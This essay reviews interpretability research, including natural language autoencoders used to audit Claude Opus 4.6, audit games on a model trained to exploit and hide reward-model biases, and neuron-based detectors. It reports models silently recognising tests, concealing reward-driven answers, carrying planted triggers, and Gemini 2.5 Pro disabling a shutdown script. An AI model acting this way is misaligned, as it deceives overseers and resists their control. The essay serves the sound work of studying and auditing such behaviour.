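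Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They switched off one weight, and a language model wrote a rule for where in a text this mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least three quarters of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most a quarter. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in another. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test.

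Methods that need less compute may also lose less accuracy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) doesn't restrict the weights, but lets only a few neurons in each MLP be active at a time. These neurons are mostly easy to label, and making the MLPs moderately wider can make up for the loss in performance. Like Cammarata's results on neurons, this suggests that making a model's parts readable can reduce performance much less than making its connections readable.

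### Accurate forecasts without an explanation

Scientists often want to know why something happens as well as predict it accurately. In weather forecasting, for example, Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an ensemble of 32 networks that predicted four variables, such as the temperature near the ground, for the whole globe. Its developers used almost no knowledge about the weather, yet its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European centre. By 2024, other networks had outperformed the traditional physical models.

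The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that neural networks can fail to help us understand the world because of "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than because of their opacity. Doctors have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. Without independent evidence of which features in the photographs are connected to orientation, its accuracy does not help us understand orientation, and reading all its weights would not supply that evidence.

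The pneumonia patients also show that Sullivan is right about the second case. The additive model's asthma curve was readable, but understanding what it meant required knowledge of hospitals. That doesn't make opacity harmless. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding, and that failing to understand the network limits our understanding of why something happens.

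Beisbart explains this in a later paper, using the example of a network that correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand from the prediction why the storm occurs, scientists need a correct explanation that they accept, are justified in accepting, and can use to reason about similar cases. A network could meet these conditions only if it contained an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. Beisbart agrees with the optimists that researchers can still use networks to gather information for an explanation of their own. Meteorologists could, for instance, change the sea temperature in the input and see whether the storm disappears from the forecast.

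### Features that people have no concepts for

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) raises a different worry, that a network might succeed by using a real regularity for which people have no concept. Such a network would be an "actually smart Hans", and its predictions would be ahead of scientific understanding. The original Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The classifier that recognised wolves by snow relied on a similar trick, and in both cases people could describe the trick once they found it. Boge discusses AlphaFold2, which predicted about two thirds of the protein structures in a 2020 contest to within experimental accuracy. Its developers built in some knowledge of physics and evolution, but biologists cannot learn from that which patterns the network found for itself.

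The usual methods for finding concepts in networks are poorly suited to this problem. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that users have to supply or recognise the concepts themselves, through examples. According to one method, a network had learned the concept "airplane" while learning to recognise hangars, but the network may instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. A method that chooses from a fixed list of human concepts will return the nearest one, even if the right one is missing.

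Networks can predict well without their parts standing for anything in the world, so there may be no concept to find in those parts. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that the inputs and outputs stand for real quantities, but that scientists have no good reason to assume the same of individual hidden neurons or weights. Duede therefore places trained networks among highly idealised models, such as simulations of flowing liquids in which particles jump between points on a grid.

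Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), thinks even this is too generous to general-purpose networks. Scientists who use an idealised model decide what its parts stand for and reason from them to the world, whereas with a general-purpose network they only read off the result. Methods such as probes and interventions explain the network's own activity, which does not necessarily explain the weather. Kieval proposes choosing the architecture on theoretical grounds. If the design builds in something scientists know about the system, they have some reason to think that what the network learns will reflect the system's structure.

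In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formula that best matched the transformer's predictions made no physical sense, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

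You can predict a planet's next position without knowing the forces on it. If a planet on a circular orbit has moved from 0° to 10° and then to 20°, it will be at 30° next. You need the law of gravity for new questions, such as how fast the planet would have to move on a circular orbit of the same size if the star were four times as heavy. It would have to move twice as fast. The transformer's accuracy on orbits was therefore no evidence that it had learned the law. It may still have had some information about gravity, since the experiment tested only what further training could easily bring out.

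Lemos and colleagues had used a more constrained network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They built in the assumptions that bodies act on each other in pairs, with equal and opposite forces, and that a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. They trained the network on the movements of the Sun, planets and moons, and a formula search then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the forces it had learned. The built-in assumptions helped to make the network readable, but the researchers had to know a good part of the answer beforehand.

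### Who pays for readability

Choosing a readable model, or choosing not to, often harms someone other than the person who makes the choice. A lender that uses an additive model gives up some profit and will misjudge some borrowers whom a pretrained network would have judged correctly. If the lender uses the network instead, an applicant may be unable to learn the reason for a refusal or point out a mistake in it. In the pneumonia project, the network would have been slightly more accurate for patients in general but worse for patients with asthma. It had the better average score because learning the asthma pattern counted as a success.

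A lender or hospital can at least measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by tuning an additive model and an opaque one on its own data. If they score about the same, it gives up only the effort of the comparison. If the opaque model is clearly better, people can weigh the lost accuracy against the harm that an undetected error would do.

Nobody has yet trained a full-size language model with readable connections. A company that trained a large weight-sparse model would pay for the extra computing itself, while much of the benefit of being able to check the model would go to users and the public. Competitors with dense models could offer a better product for far less money.

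Weather forecasters are in the easiest position, because they can use a neural network to predict the weather and physical equations to explain it. They would lose something only if the network's better forecasts led them to stop working on the equations.

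## What partial explanations have done in audits of deployed models

Companies release large language models even though nobody can fully explain how they work. Before a release, a company's researchers usually audit the model by looking for unwanted behaviour and trying to find its cause. Any explanation they use covers only part of the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that trained researchers have to interpret the results of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, and it introduces a tool that gives its results in English.

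### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the tool works. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts activations into another form and tries to rebuild them from it. The other form is a short text instead of a list of features. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

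1. A program runs the original model on some text and records the residual stream at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The recorded activations take the place of one word's embedding in this prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, using fewer than 500 tokens in all.
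3. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces its own version of the activations.
4. The program measures the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, and adjusts both models to reduce it.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its choice of words can't be adjusted by small amounts, as gradient descent requires. Training makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely.

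Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that the NLA reproduces:

share = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance of the activations from their mean

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

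### Why the description may be false

This training does not reward true statements. If the verbaliser wrote "blue" whenever the activations represented Russian, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the error would be just as low. In early experiments, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, and penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

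To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or changed the order of their passages, and gave the results to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description can still be wrong. When a prompt contained the first line of a poem about a carrot, the description from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Such errors are common, and further training did not make them much rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general subject were right more often than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false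 one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

These findings concern statements about the prompt, which anyone can check against the prompt itself, but statements about what the model is planning or assuming can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may add its own inferences. If the activations represented only vodka, it might write that the user is Russian even though the original model had not inferred this.

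The researchers tested some of these statements by intervening in the model. In the poem, the descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, and Opus 4.6 normally completes the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

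A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the new answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

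### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

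The pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from weak clues. The model could have learned this if someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This evidence is independent of the NLA, which had supplied the hypothesis. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

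In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer, which the researchers took to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

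Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. This affects what an evaluation can show, since a model may behave differently when it is not being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

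For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. They treated this as roughly the false-alarm rate. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence on its own. Changes in the rate are more informative. The rate tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, and it rose or fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested.

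The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions. It does not measure how strongly the model "believes" that it is in a test. If the descriptions of 50 tokens in a response each had an independent 1% chance of mentioning an evaluation, 39% of responses would contain at least one mention.

### An audit with a known answer

Real audits have no list of correct findings, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a planted problem. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of the biases and to hide why it did so.

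An AI agent then had to investigate the model. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not if it merely noticed the chocolate. Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12–15% with an NLA and less than 3% without one. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer, and read descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models. The agents could do this without searching the model's training data, a step that had been essential in earlier work. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because their features covered single biases but not the idea that connected them.

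The benefit depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

At a success rate of 12%, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of including at least one success. But most of the ten reports would miss the cause, and in a real audit nobody would have the right answer to grade them against. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned the invented study too. Its correct descriptions may have come partly from that knowledge, and not only from the activations it was describing. This hardly matters for finding the cause, but it would matter to someone who wanted to explain one particular answer.

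### Single neurons as detectors

An auditor can also use parts of the model as detectors. In the second of their two posts on neurons, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons in open models can detect harmful text. A simple detector flags a passage when a chosen neuron's activation passes a threshold. They chose neurons using either a Claude agent or a similarity search over the passages that most activate each neuron, an automated description of it, and the words its output makes more likely.

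The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is to be expected, since a classifier can combine many activations and adjust their weights to fit the labels, while a neuron responds to whatever it happened to learn in training. But a neuron needs no labelled examples, so an auditor could use one to look for a kind of harm for which nobody has collected any. Neurons were also about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. Researchers still dispute whether most neurons have a single function, but a neuron can serve as a detector without having one, as long as it works on the text being examined.

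Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. In models with planted behaviours, such as a response that appears only after a secret trigger, this comparison helped an auditor find what had been planted. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test could easily miss this, because the model's answers get worse in both cases.

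### Why two teams changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measure progress on "proxy tasks". These tasks can be tested on today's models and resemble what researchers ultimately want to do, such as finding a goal that others have hidden in a model.

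Their reasons come largely from their own work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to reduce the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but could not say what a given reduction would make possible. It learned more from practical tasks. The researchers had expected detectors built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar text, but they were mostly wrong. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods did better.

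The team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations for prompts about being tested and for prompts about ordinary use, and subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. The researchers did not need to explain how the model recognises a test, and Nanda contrasted their success with how little attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed.

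Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment, and they don't want all of it to stop. They accept that the most important discoveries may come from research without a fixed task, but disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They also acknowledge that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do well on a test full of them but fail on a more careful liar. Nanda has elsewhere been more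 pessimistic about full understanding, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports his view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

Anthropic's team gave partly different reasons a year later. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have behaved badly in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and that somebody has to find the causes and explain them to the public. Models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning explains less than it used to. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that turn activations into text work well enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

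The two teams also work differently. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey prefers to explore a strange behaviour freely and uses a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end. The DeepMind team recommends limiting exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then looking for a task that the findings help with.

### The case for complete explanations

ARC still works towards complete explanations. Its standard is that researchers should be able to deduce a network's performance from its structure. This is much stricter than success on a task, but it lets researchers judge when they have finished, which they can't do from a collection of useful findings. For example, someone satisfied with the neuron labels in ARC's 432-weight network would not have known how much they left unexplained.

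DeepMind's team could cite the same example as evidence that the goal is too distant, since large language models have billions of times as many weights. ARC's own director gives the programme less than even odds of success. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many researchers should work on something that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked.

Cammarata, who thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition, is more optimistic. He recommends "rapid normal science" on the neurons and circuits themselves, with AI agents running most of the experiments. If he is right, DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders reflect the limits of that tool more than the nature of the networks. Tigges and colleagues offer some support. They found that a language model given only a neuron's description could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than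 anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. But this result doesn't show how neurons interact.

Others object to how the pragmatic approach selects research. One reader replied to the DeepMind team that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a task, whatever scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. On this view, NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and the description may be invented.

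The criticism is correct about NLAs as explanations, but it is less convincing about their use in the Opus 4.6 audit, where the researchers treated the descriptions as leads and looked for other evidence. An unreliable description can still be useful if it leads to evidence that settles the matter, but this approach is harder to use when the descriptions provide no lead.

### What an audit can miss

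The faulty training data and the attribution graph for 491 show that an audit can find a cause and confirm it by other means. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because an NLA examines only a small part of what happens in a model. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer could take five million tokens of text, so researchers have to choose which tokens to examine. If signs of a problem appeared at 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them 82% of the time.

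This probably happened in one of the tests of Opus 4.6, where the NLA detected the model's suspicion of an evaluation less often than the model wrote about it. The NLA's descriptions did not mention an evaluation even at tokens right next to such a statement, so a larger sample might not have helped much.

Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect it. The descriptions never account for all of the activations either. If the reconstruction captures 70% of the variation, nobody knows whether the missing 30% contains anything important.

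The choice of layer can also determine the result. In the model trained on the invented Oxford study, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle. When the researchers trained another NLA on a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but never the reward models that connected them. An auditor with only the second NLA would have found several real biases but no sign that they shared a cause.
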